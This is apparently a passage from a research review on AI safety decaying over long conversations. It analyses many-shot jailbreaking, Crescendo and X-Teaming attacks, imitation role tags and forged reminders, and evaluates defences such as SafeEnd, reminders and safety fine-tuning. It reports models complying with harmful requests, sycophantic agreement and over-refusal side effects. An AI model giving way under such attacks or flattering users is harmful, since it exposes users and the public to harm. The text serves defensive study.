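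A simpler theory would treat every example as an equal piece of evidence. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode, with a small starting probability λ of being in the harmful one. After k harmful examples, each adding evidence a, the odds are

log(odds of harmful mode) = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + k·a

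On this account the NLL of a harmful reply would fall at a steady rate until the reply became likely, but a power law falls steeply at first and then slowly. In the worked example above, the first 10 shots lower the NLL from 20 to 6.3, and the next 90 lower it only to 2. Later examples must therefore provide less evidence than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues add a correction for examples that repeat one another, while Bigelow and colleagues fit the same sort of curve with a different Bayesian model.

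Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for the two modes from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They found that two clusters described its activations better than one, three or four. But the activations came from prompts with different kinds of examples, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

### Safety training raises the intercept

To find out whether more of the usual safety training would solve the problem, Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at successive points in a model's training. They did this while the model learned from sample replies and again during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more probable. In both cases the intercept rose, so the model became less likely to give a harmful reply to a prompt with few examples, but the exponent did not fall. Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a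 model's probabilities are concentrated, which might have raised the intercept by itself. The researchers adjusted the sharpness to check this and found that it explained only a small part of the rise.

They then trained models on the attack itself. The prompts contained one to ten shots, with every combination of harmful and harmless questions, example answers and final requests, but the reply the model learned to give was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 shots, the intercept rose again and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, with prompts of up to ten shots, had the same result. Raising the share of attack prompts to as much as half of that part of the training made no real difference. The floor K also changed little.

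The same experiment included harmless examples in the context. As training went on, these stopped making a harmless reply more probable, because the model already gave harmless replies without them. Harmful examples kept their effect. The training had apparently taught the model to reply harmlessly by default without weakening its tendency to follow a pattern that contradicts the default.

This training raised the starting level and delayed the failure but did not stop the decay. Anthropic also concluded that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Anil and colleagues point out that a delay may be enough for a model with a short context window. The evidence that the slope persists after training is limited to 30 shots on models from 2023. It also applies to particular training recipes rather than to training in general, since Ackerman and Panickssery later found that fine-tuning can flatten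 the slope.

### Refusal examples and warnings in the prompt

The researchers also tried changing the prompt before it reached the model. One defence placed 20 harmful questions, each followed by one of Claude's refusals, before the attack. Another placed a paragraph before the attack warning the model that the question might be an attempt to trick it, and a one-sentence reminder after the attack. The table gives the success rates on prompts with 205 shots.

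| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals before the attack | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the attack | 2% |

The paper's main text says these figures are for deception questions, but its appendix says the questions came from all four categories of harm. The appendix fits the figures better, because the attack's success rates against Claude at 205 shots average 59 percent across the four categories, compared with 73 percent for deception alone.

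The 20 refusals were probably too few. If examples count as evidence, they can't outweigh 205 compliant replies, and Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to add refusals in proportion to the length of each attack. The warnings worked at every length from 8 to 205 shots, probably because the closing reminder always comes right before the reply. The experiment did not test the two warnings separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

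It also did not measure the warnings' side effects. The opening paragraph told the model to feel free to refuse, which could easily make it refuse more harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues inserted eight harmless examples into every prompt, the models did worse on ordinary tests. The average score of Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 59.2 to 56.1. The researchers therefore propose a detector that inserts the examples only when the risk is uncertain, lets clearly harmless requests through unchanged and refuses clearly harmful ones. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had put mitigations in place, and that classifying and modifying prompts had worked better than fine-tuning. It had also briefed other AI developers before publishing.

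### Tests on later models

The attack has not worked equally well on all models since Claude 2.0. At OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried it on o1-preview and o1-mini, early examples of models that reason at length before answering. It succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a set of harmful requests, although the models had no training against this attack. On reworded versions of the same requests, success reached 25 percent, and more reasoning did not seem to help. The researchers found that many of these cases were ambiguous, so a reply could be scored as harmful without clearly breaking OpenAI's policy.

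The results were clearer for arithmetic, where the examples were meant to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42 for every sum. When the amount of reasoning was fixed, longer attacks succeeded more often, as the power law would predict. The success rate of a given attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. One possible explanation, which Zaremba and colleagues did not test, is that the model's reasoning puts many new tokens about the actual problem between the examples and the answer.

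Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found a more complicated pattern in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. With an instruction to behave safely, the models mostly resisted the attacks, but weakened somewhat near the maximum length. With a hostile instruction, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, then rose again near the limit. Success depended more on the prompt's length than on the number of examples in it.

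The examples did not need to be harmful. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened the safeguards at least as much as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text also weakened them. Kim and colleagues conclude that the attack exposes a weakness in handling long inputs rather than teaching the model a harmful pattern. However, their main experiments used a hostile instruction throughout, which may have pushed the model towards harm while the filler only weakened the effect of its training. Anil and colleagues studied a different situation. In a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, harmful examples did more damage than harmless ones, as one would expect from in-context learning. After that training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones.

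Zhang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that attacks still succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples grew. All the models they tested take images as well as text. None of these later studies fitted the 2024 formula to a current frontier model, so it isn't known whether such models have a smaller exponent, a higher intercept or a floor that the attack can't get past.

### Invented exchanges and real conversations

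An ordinary user can't easily reproduce the attack. Anil and colleagues sent the whole invented dialogue as a single query through a programming interface, because consumer apps such as ChatGPT do not let users insert a false history. In a real conversation, the model wrote each of its earlier replies, so harmful examples can accumulate only if it has already begun to fail. The power law does not explain that first failure.

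It also suggests that a few failures would not be enough to cause many more. Based on the results for Claude 2.0, the chance of another harmful reply to the serious requests would be about 1 percent or less after eight harmful replies in a transcript. It would take 64 for the chance to reach about a third in three of the four categories. But the share of safe replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversations roughly halved by the sixth reply. The number of earlier harmful replies can't explain a drop that fast, unless the models they tested were far more affected by such examples than Claude 2.0. More likely causes are a persistent user who adapts to each answer and a request that builds on the previous one.

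A real conversation also tends to stay on one subject. Anil and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 still refused requests about deception when all the examples concerned discrimination, but refused less often when the examples covered a broad mixture of other subjects. A model that gives in on one topic may therefore still refuse requests on unrelated ones.

The effect of harmful examples also depends on how they are presented in the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice, about risky investments or extreme sports, and then asked it unrelated questions. About 30 percent of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned when the advice appeared as earlier prompts and responses, compared with below 1 percent when the same advice appeared as documents to consult.

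Further experiments with the investment advice showed that the important cue was a request to continue in the same style. A log of the assistant's bad answers led to misaligned replies 3.9 percent of the time, but adding this request raised the rate to 52.3 percent. Documents with the same request led to misaligned replies 68 percent of the time, so the text did not have to look like the model's own work. Liu and colleagues also placed the advice in actual multi-turn histories, either as the assistant's own turns or as the output of a software tool. When asked to continue, Gemini followed both, while Grok 4.1 largely ignored the tool output. Several other frontier models showed no difference between examples and documents.

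Few users ask a chat model to keep behaving as it has so far, so the model's past mistakes may influence it less than the invented ones in the attack. But the study used only eight examples and measured whether bad behaviour spread to unrelated questions. A user who keeps asking about the same harmful subject gives the model a much closer pattern to follow, and a long conversation can contain far more than eight bad replies.

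The power law does not cover long conversations that contain no harmful replies. Kim and colleagues' results with harmless text suggest that length alone may make a model less safe, but mainly when the context includes a hostile instruction. Anil and colleagues cite the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in long conversations in 2023, before the company limited their length, as an example of how hard it is to train a model for everything a long context may contain. They do not claim that their formula explains the chatbot's behaviour.

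The power law may apply more directly to bad habits that don't involve refusing. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, so any consistent feature of a model's replies, including agreement with the user, could strengthen itself. In Allan Brooks's conversation, each message in which ChatGPT agreed with him added another example of an assistant agreeing. If the power law holds in such cases, most of the effect would build up early, and starting a new chat would remove it. A reminder to challenge the user would have to overcome many earlier replies in which the model agreed.

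## Repeating or strengthening the safety instruction

The easiest remedy for a system prompt that loses influence is to repeat the instruction later in the conversation. A deployer can do this even with a model that is available only through an API.

### What a reminder changes

A reminder can help in two ways. It puts the instruction closer to the model's next reply, and it adds more evidence of how this assistant behaves. Closeness helps only if the model gives recent text more weight than old text. If attention were uniform, repeating a 100-token rule in a 10,000-token transcript would raise the rule's share of attention from 1 to about 2 percent, wherever the copy appeared.

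The evidence explanation makes a different prediction. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues proposed for many-shot attacks, each harmful example adds a fixed amount a to the log odds of harmful behaviour. If each refusal in the context subtracts the same amount, k harmful examples and r refusals give

log(odds of harmful mode) = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + (k − r)·a

If quantity matters more, the number of refusals has to grow with the number of harmful examples, and their position makes no difference. If recency matters more, a single reminder might be enough for a transcript of any length, but only if it comes near the end.

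Deployers can choose what a reminder contains, where it goes and when it appears. It can be the full system prompt, a short rule, an example of a refusal, or a summary of the signs of risk so far. It can go before the conversation, in the middle, or next to the user's latest message. It can appear at every turn, at fixed intervals, or only when triggered, for example by the length of the chat or an alarm from a classifier.

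### Timing and content in a persona experiment

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, compares several of these options, though in role-playing rather than harm avoidance. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek always played the friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. A falling score means the student is losing the assigned character.

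The researchers tried three kinds of reminder. The first told the model in two sentences to remember its persona, and the second repeated the full persona description. For the third, a separate model compared each symptom's current rating with its rating at turn 4 and wrote a few sentences on what the student should express more or less. The software removed each reminder after one reply. Scheduled reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders could come after any rating from turn 8 to turn 24 if the score had moved by about 4.3 points or more since turn 4.

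| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Pointer | Scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Pointer | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Custom correction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the reminders slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Triggered reminders did no better overall than scheduled ones. The trigger typically went off four or five times out of a possible five for the pointer and the full persona, so it was hardly selective, and it could act only after the drift had happened. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than the pointer in the pooled conversations. For a student with moderate symptoms, the pointer did not differ significantly from no reminder.

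The custom correction was by far the most effective, but the researchers call this result exploratory. They used the same 18 symptoms to write the correction and to score the outcome, so the method may have prepared the model for that particular test. They also did not test custom corrections on a fixed schedule.

The design probably understates what reminders can do. The percentages in the table cover only the period after turn 8, when the first reminder could take effect. By then, the students without reminders had lost roughly 8 points of their eventual 20-point loss. Each rated stretch also contained two of the student's replies, and a reminder reached only one of them. Even so, on the fixed schedule the score changed by less than one point on average over a stretch with a reminder and fell by about five over a stretch without one, although the stretches without reminders include the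 steep early decline.

The score fell again once the reminder was gone, even though the replies written under it stayed in the transcript as examples of the right behaviour. This suggests that, at least for a persona, a nearby instruction matters more than accumulated examples of following it. The study did not test a reminder before every reply, which would be the natural next step.

None of this evidence measures harm avoidance. The models' default manner works against the ADHD persona, whereas training already favours refusing to help with weapons, so a reminder of that rule may not need to change the models' behaviour as much. The meal planner's calorie rule is probably more like the persona in this respect.

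### One refusal after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested SafeEnd, a method that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests by adding an exchange to the end of the input, after the attacker's request. In this 16-word exchange, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The wording is the same for every model and attack.

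They tested SafeEnd against many-shot jailbreaking and multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan and adapt the conversation. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled the reply harmful, before and after SafeEnd.

| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
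|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

Results on a second set of requests, AdvBench, were similar. The paper describes the main test as using 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere it gives the same results without a defense for 64 examples with Llama and apparently for 256 with Qwen, so the exact length of the attacks is unclear.

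Attacks on the defended models did not become more successful as they grew longer. Between 32 and 256 examples, the success rate against the undefended Qwen rose from 22.0 to 39.5 percent, while with SafeEnd it stayed at 3.5 percent or less. We would expect this pattern if SafeEnd stops the decay rather than only raising the starting level of safety, although 256 examples is a limited range and these models are from 2024 and 2025.

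### Why one refusal might outweigh many harmful examples

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a drift in the model's activations. In Llama and Qwen, they placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples and recorded the activation at its last token. They projected these activations onto two directions that captured most of the difference between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts, which the models refuse. They moved step by step towards the harmless side as examples were added, and were entirely on that side at 16.

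The researchers interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Reading N harmful examples changes the activation Z for a request x roughly as one training step on those examples would:

Z*(x) ≈ Z(x) − (η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the training loss on example i, which is low when the model gives the harmful answer, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and η is the step size. A refusal should push in the opposite direction. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training maps many kinds of harmful request onto a small refusal region, so a single refusal gives a large push in the right direction.

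This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the formula averages the shift over the examples, so 64 similar examples would move the activation no further than one would. To produce the growing drift that the researchers observed, it would need a sum instead, or a step size that increases with N. Second, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. SafeEnd's exchange comes after the request, so it cannot change the request's activations or return them to the refusal region. It can affect only the tokens that follow, including those from which the reply begins. The benefit may be real even if the explanation is wrong, and closeness to the reply explains it more simply.

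### Whether position explains the difference

Placing twenty refusals before a many-shot attack barely protected Claude 2.0. A test by Chen and colleagues helps to explain why. They put the same exchange in three different places in attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Place of the refusal | Many-shot success | Crescendo success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 71.5% |
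| In the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0% |

One refusal placed at the start lowered many-shot success by 5.5 points, not much less than the 7-point drop from 20 refusals against Claude. The same refusal placed at the end removed nearly all of the attack's success. Since only the position changed, position must account for most of the gap between SafeEnd and refusals placed first. An effect of position also fits the result that warnings, one of which came after the attack, cut many-shot success from 61 to 2 percent. If every example counted equally as evidence regardless of position, the three positions would have given the same result.

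It is less clear that the refusal itself caused the drop in attack success. The experiment had no placebo, such as a harmless question and answer in the same place, and Ding and colleagues found that a placebo improved compliance with output formats as much as their reminder did. The question and refusal also come between the request and the reply, which is an odd place for them. A model might simply continue from the refusal, and a classifier would count that as safe. Attack success fell to exactly zero in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and multi-turn attack, which would fit this explanation.

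The scores on harmless tasks are evidence against the extreme version of this worry, since a model that ignored the real question would fail them. Llama's average over seven tests of reasoning, knowledge, conversation and long documents fell only from 33.9 to 33.6. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent for Llama and from 19.3 to 19.7 percent for Qwen. On a second set of harmless questions, Qwen's refusals rose from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. By comparison, MUSE, a method that fine-tunes the model on multi-turn safety data, raised Llama's refusals on the first set to 28 percent.

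SafeEnd also needs little computation. It added about 0.05 seconds to a reply after 64 harmful examples, and its length stays at a few dozen tokens however long the conversation gets. A deployer would still need to know how the model behaves with SafeEnd after a long, friendly chat with no attack, because a sudden refusal in the transcript might make it needlessly wary. The researchers also did not test attackers who know about the exchange and could tell the model in advance to disregard the next question and its answer.

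### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

Repeating an instruction word for word does not help a model that has lost track of what the user said. In May 2026, OpenAI described a different kind of reminder, called a safety summary. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk or intent to harm others. ChatGPT receives these notes later if they are relevant to a serious concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

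OpenAI designed the summaries mainly to carry information from one conversation to another. A user might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday, then start a new chat on Thursday and ask a question that looks innocent without Monday's context. The same approach could in principle help with a single conversation that is too long for the context window.

The update also included new policies and training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs within a conversation. OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations. It reports that performance in long single conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

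OpenAI credits the gains in single conversations to the update as a whole, so the summaries' own contribution is unknown and may be small. It also gives no starting rates. If a 50 percent improvement means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most 67 percent before the update, and at least a third of replies weren't safe. The tests were deliberately hard, so this is weak evidence about ordinary chats. The figures also don't show whether safe replies still become rarer as a conversation grows.

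In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here than in most summaries, because an invented sign of risk could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist researching a plot as someone in danger. Users in OpenAI's internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and without them.

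### Claude's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic uses a more conventional reminder in its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt dated 9 November, explains that the company may append a "long_conversation_reminder" to the user's message to help Claude keep its instructions over long conversations. Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise continue as normal. *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* marks this description as new in the 18 January 2026 version. The reminder goes at the end of the transcript, where SafeEnd worked best.

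The published prompts describe the reminder without quoting it. Users have posted what they believe to be its text, and much of it closely matches passages on wellbeing and emojis in the Opus 4.5 system prompt, along with a ban on opening a reply with praise. If the text is genuine, the reminder partly repeats the system prompt. Its current wording may differ. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude receives instructions that Anthropic leaves out of its published prompts.

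Some users dislike the effect. According to UX Magazine's *the long conversation problem*, the reminder tells Claude to stop treating the user's ideas as valuable, look for flaws in them and watch for symptoms of mental illness. Users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning, which the magazine compares to hearing a restaurant manager tell a waiter to stop being friendly to a customer who has stayed too long. Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders*, written for people who form relationships with AI, describes a new wave of reminders in 2026 and claims that they appear once a conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something.

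Both accounts come from critics, and neither measures how often Claude became colder or whether its advice got worse. Some loss of warmth may be intended. A reminder to question the user's ideas might have helped Allan Brooks, for example. But conversation length is a crude sign of danger. A user who has spent 100 rounds editing a novel would get the same change of tone without knowing why.

Later prompts address part of the complaint, though they may not have been written in response to it. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude not to speculate about a user's mental state, not to name a diagnosis the user has not mentioned, and not to mistake reasonable disagreement for detachment from reality. The prompt still includes the long-conversation reminder.

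None of these prompts comes with a figure for how much the reminder improves safety. Anthropic did find that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt than with no system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. This suggests that safety instructions still help a recent model, but it doesn't show that they prevent decay or that repeating them adds anything.

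### Context, cost and authority

Repeated reminders can leave less room for the conversation itself. The system prompt in Anthropic's illustrative coding session is 4,200 tokens long. If software inserted it again every round and kept each copy, 40 copies would take up 168,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. Changing the original system prompt instead uses no extra space, but the model must then reprocess the whole history, because it can reuse stored computation only when the text is unchanged from the beginning.

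Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a way around both problems. Developers can add an instruction in the system role late in the conversation, so the earlier computation stays valid. A newer option makes the message apply for only one turn. Anthropic says the message then stays in the record but uses no tokens. The reminders in the persona experiment also lasted only one turn, and its scores suggest that a developer would have to send a new one for every reply that matters.

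The role a reminder appears in also affects its authority. A reminder at the end of a user's message may be a fake that the user typed. Anthropic therefore tells Claude in its system prompts that the company will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be cautious about tagged text in user messages. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder can at most make it stricter. A message in the system role is safer because it takes priority over the user's wishes when the two conflict.

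Even a genuine reminder in the system role may not work. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can ignore a system message placed right after a software tool's output, because the company trains them to distrust instructions that arrive there. It also trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, and advises developers to state what has changed instead of telling the model to ignore what the user said. On that advice, a reminder that the user mentioned suicidal thoughts 80 rounds ago should work better than an order to stop being friendly.

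## Safety fine-tuning on long contexts

Safety fine-tuning would spare deployers from repeating reminders, but Anil and colleagues found that it raised the intercept of the power law without slowing the decline. Researchers disagree about whether other kinds of training can slow it.

### Practice at breaking the pattern

Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 4,000 examples. Many were many-shot attacks, in which 8 to 65 invented exchanges show an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user. Each attack ended with a reply that broke the pattern by refusing or answering politely, and the training made only that last reply more probable. The other examples were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, which the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. They included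 the puzzles to protect this ability, called in-context learning.

The training attacks also varied in their role tags, the special tokens that mark who wrote each message. An attacker who types these tags can make invented exchanges look like real conversation history. The company hosting the model can strip the tags from user input, but the attacker can then type imitations, such as "(Assistant)". Half of the training attacks used real tags and half used imitations.

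In the tests, the same 100 questions followed a growing number of examples, so the tests are a fixed probe. Two of the four question sets, Harmful2 and Harmful3, came from sources the training had not used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table averages their verdicts for attacks with real tags. The longest attacks had 48 shots, except on Harmful3, where they had 28.

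| Question set | Original model, no shots | Original model, most shots | Fine-tuned, no shots | Fine-tuned, most shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 93.5% | 55% | 97% | 98% |
| Harmful2 | 99% | 71% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Harmful3 | 98.5% | 78.5% | 99.5% | 96% |
| Insults | 98% | 3.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The original model avoided harm less reliably on every test set as the context grew, and its performance collapsed on Insults. The fine-tuned model's performance hardly changed, so the training prevented this decline within the range tested.

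Stripping the role tags helped even without fine-tuning, bringing the original model to 99 or 100 percent on the three harmful sets, but only to 27 or 46 percent on Insults, depending on the judge. This defence would not help in a real conversation that has gone wrong, because the model wrote the bad replies itself and the tags are genuine.

### How flat the slope became

Ackerman and Panickssery also measured the average per-token NLL of given harmful replies. The next table shows the change in the logarithm of that NLL each time the number of shots doubled. A negative number means harmful replies became more likely.

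| Question set | Tags stripped, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned, tags stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With neither defence, the slope on Insults was also −0.013, and the slopes on the other three sets were steeper than with the tags stripped. Fine-tuning removed the decline on three sets but only reduced it on Harmful1, even though the training attacks included questions from the same source. The small slope that remains on Harmful1 could still matter, because the original model collapsed on Insults with a slope of only −0.013.

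Ackerman and Panickssery judged that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on Harmful1 at an NLL of about 1 per token, and projected that it would reach this value at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. The estimate is rough because the fitted line, with an intercept of 0.10 and a slope of −0.011 ± 0.002, could cross that value anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 shots.

The slope also can't show which part of the power law the training changed. With exponent α and floor K, the slope on logarithmic axes is

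−α · (1 − K / NLL(n))

A flat line may therefore mean that α is small or that the floor K makes up most of the NLL. A higher floor would be the better result, because the NLL would stay above it at any context length.

### Side effects

A model that resists patterns in its context could lose useful abilities. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this with an in-context learning task that gave no instructions. Each example was 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 matching "odds" and "evens", and the model had to work out the rule. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also kept its score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation.

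In a test on 200 harmless requests that sound harmful and 200 harmful ones, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests without refusing fewer of the harmful ones. Its training included polite answers as well as refusals, which may have helped.

The only visible drawback was in style. After long, harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies in side-by-side comparisons. For example, on how to avoid diabetes, the original gave a detailed numbered list and the fine-tuned model gave a short paragraph. When the judges rated each reply separately, the share of appropriate replies to real chat users fell from 93 to 88 percent according to one judge and from 78 to 69 percent according to the other. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a 10-point loss. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more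 varied ordinary conversations in the training data would fix this.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and Anil and colleagues' to the imitation role tags in their own training data. Presumably, a model that learns to recognise imitation tags also learns to treat the invented exchanges as text the user typed, not as a record of its own behaviour. But the fine-tuned model also resisted attacks that used real tags, where it had no imitation to recognise.

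In one variant, the researchers also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies, to sharpen the distinction between real and imitation tags. The slopes flattened a lot, which partly supports their explanation. They abandoned the method because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour.

The range of shots may be a better explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested with up to 30, so they measured how well the model resisted attacks longer than those in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 65 shots and tested with up to 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest in training. Their model could have learned to resist 48 shots without learning to resist 500.

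In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from their context, so a flat slope may be easier to achieve in a model with 8 billion parameters than in a frontier model.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn downwards again with more shots than they could test. They consider this unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope with hundreds of shots. That evidence is weak here because the slopes in those models were steep throughout, and training had not flattened them.

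The limit of 48 shots came from the model's context window, which Ackerman and Panickssery give as 8,192 tokens. But in *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same Llama model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, enough for several hundred shots, so anyone with the fine-tuned model could check whether it fails at around 256 shots.

To find the cause of the flatter slope, a researcher could train four copies of one model, each with a different combination of imitation tags (present or absent) and maximum attack length (10 or 65 shots). The researcher would then test each copy on attacks of several hundred shots. If the tags matter, both copies trained with them should have flat slopes. If the range of attack lengths matters, the decline should return in each copy when attacks are longer than any it trained on. Repeating the experiment with a much larger model would test the effect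 of size.

### Steering vectors that mark the author

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering against the same attack. They aimed to change the model's impression of who had written the text, rather than push it towards refusing, reasoning that a model would not imitate harmful replies it attributed to the user. They used three vectors: one from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing, one from the difference between activations on the real user and assistant tags, and one from the difference between activations on text inside those tags.

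At every layer and strength tested, adding the vectors either failed to reduce the jailbreaks or disrupted the model's normal processing along with the attack.

They then suspected that the model was treating the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they added vectors during fine-tuning to let it learn to use them. Some were random, and the model learned others along with its weights. None reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They also tried first training the model on exercises that required it to read the vectors, such as repeating only the tokens marked as the assistant's. The model mastered the exercises, but the skill did not help it refuse after an attack.

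These failures are evidence against one use of steering on one small model. They don't show whether a vector that pushes directly towards refusal would work.

### Long documents as training data

Huang and colleagues built a training set that covers many-shot attacks and other kinds of long input. Its 17,000 examples average 40,900 tokens, and each ends in a safe reply. In some, the long text is harmless but the question is misleading or dangerous. In others, an otherwise harmless text contains harmful material, or the whole text is harmful, as in a many-shot attack. The team fine-tuned six small open models on this set, cutting texts to 32,000 tokens.

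Six models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts. The four options typically represented misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the danger but replying unsafely, and replying safely. After training, all six models chose the safe reply more often, and their general knowledge scores barely changed.

Huang and colleagues also trained on the same questions and answers without the long texts, to test whether the examples needed to be long. For further comparison, they trained on two widely used sets of short safety data. In every case, half of the training mixture was ordinary long-context examples. The figures are percentages of safe choices.

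| Safety data in the mixture | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety questions without the long texts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety in full | 54.5 | 63.7 |

They conclude that short safety data plus ordinary long data is no substitute for long safety data. The full set worked best, but the questions and answers alone produced over 60 percent of its gain in both models. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the examples, and a smaller part from their length.

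The benchmark provides little evidence about whether safety declines as contexts get longer. Before any training, Llama scored 43.2 with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 49.3 with up to 128,000, so there was no decline with length for training to fix. Training on the long safety data raised Llama's score by 7.4 points at 32,000 tokens but only 1.4 at 128,000. Qwen gained about 15 points at both lengths. The models only picked an option and never wrote a reply, so the results can't show whether they would have refused in a conversation.

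### Reinforcement learning over several turns

Developers can also train on conversations that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, but they have to decide which replies to reward. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the last reply.

Ma and colleagues build on earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply opens with compliance, the model tends to continue as though it had never had the training. Their method has the model begin every reply with two lines, one on what the user intends and whether it could cause harm, and one with a decision to comply or refuse. In one version, the reward is 1 if the decision is correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless and an actual reply follows, and 0 otherwise. This version needs no second model to judge the reply. Another version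 uses a judge and adds the option of redirecting the user safely.

The training attacks came from five published methods and had at most seven turns. The training data also included an equal number of harmless conversations. Two attempts at training went wrong. In one, replies had no length limit, so the model learned to write long answers to the easy early turns and ran out of space before the hard ones. In the other, Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all the turns, and the model became less safe because it was rewarded for complying with the harmless early turns.

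The table compares the version without a judge to other kinds of training on the same data. "Safe replies" is the average over five sets of multi-turn attacks, one of which people wrote by hand. XSB is a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

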